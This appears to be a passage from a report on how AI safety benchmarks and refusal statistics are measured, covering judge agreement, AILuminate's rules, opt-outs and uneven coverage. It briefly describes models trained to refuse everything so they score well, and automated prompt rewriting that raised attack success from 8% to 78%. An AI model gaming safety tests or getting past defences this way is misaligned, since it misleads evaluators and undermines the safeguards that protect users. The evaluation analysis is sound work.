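Evidence about AI judges from other tests is mixed. *UniSAFE* (2026), which tests models that handle both text and images, compared the average score of three judges with human ratings across 20 combinations of model and task. The correlation was 0.96, and the judges together ranked the models in the same order as people did. But in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that consult documents before they answer, three guard models agreed only moderately about the same responses, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.66. Their overall flag rates were similar, at 14%, 17% and 20%, but ShieldGemma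 flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two and more about chemical weapons and explosives. So an overall ranking may stay the same when the judge changes even if the figures for single categories, which refusal statistics report, do not.

A provider can also train a model specifically to score well on the test. AILuminate's rules discourage methods that raise a system's score more than its safety, such as teaching a model to refuse anything on the listed topics, and a company that breaks the rules risks a permanent ban. MLCommons enforces the rules partly through periodic declarations from the companies. The temptation is strong because the test contains no harmless requests, so a system that refused every prompt would be rated "Excellent". Adding harmless requests would remove this loophole. For their own evaluation, da Cruz Filho and colleagues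 set aside 600 harmless requests, many of which look like violations.

Companies can also decline to take part. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* results page lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, only under "opt out" because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. If companies that expect bad grades are the most likely to refuse, the published grades will be better than those of the market as a whole.

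Current tests also cover the categories in this report unevenly. AILuminate has a hazard category for hate and puts the sharing of intimate images without consent under sex-related crimes, but its main test is for text. A pilot for image generators used 774 prompts, all about sexual or violent content, so it did not cover artists' styles.

More fundamentally, test prompts don't reflect how real users behave. AILuminate sends 1,000 prompts per hazard, regardless of how often a provider's users make such requests. It simulates naive or moderately knowledgeable users who send one message each, but determined people adapt their prompts. In an exploratory study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval used software that rewrote prompts to get past a model's defences, and the success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

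Test results and refusal logs are therefore more useful together, because combining them gives an estimate of how many harmful requests each provider received. Suppose provider A refuses 90% of hateful test prompts and reports 900 hate refusals, while B refuses 50% and reports 2,000. Dividing each count by the refusal rate suggests that A received about 1,000 hateful requests and B about 4,000. But this calculation assumes that real requests are as easy to recognise as test prompts. If A's filter catches only 60% of the hateful requests its users send, then A received 1,500 of them, and 600 got through instead of 100.
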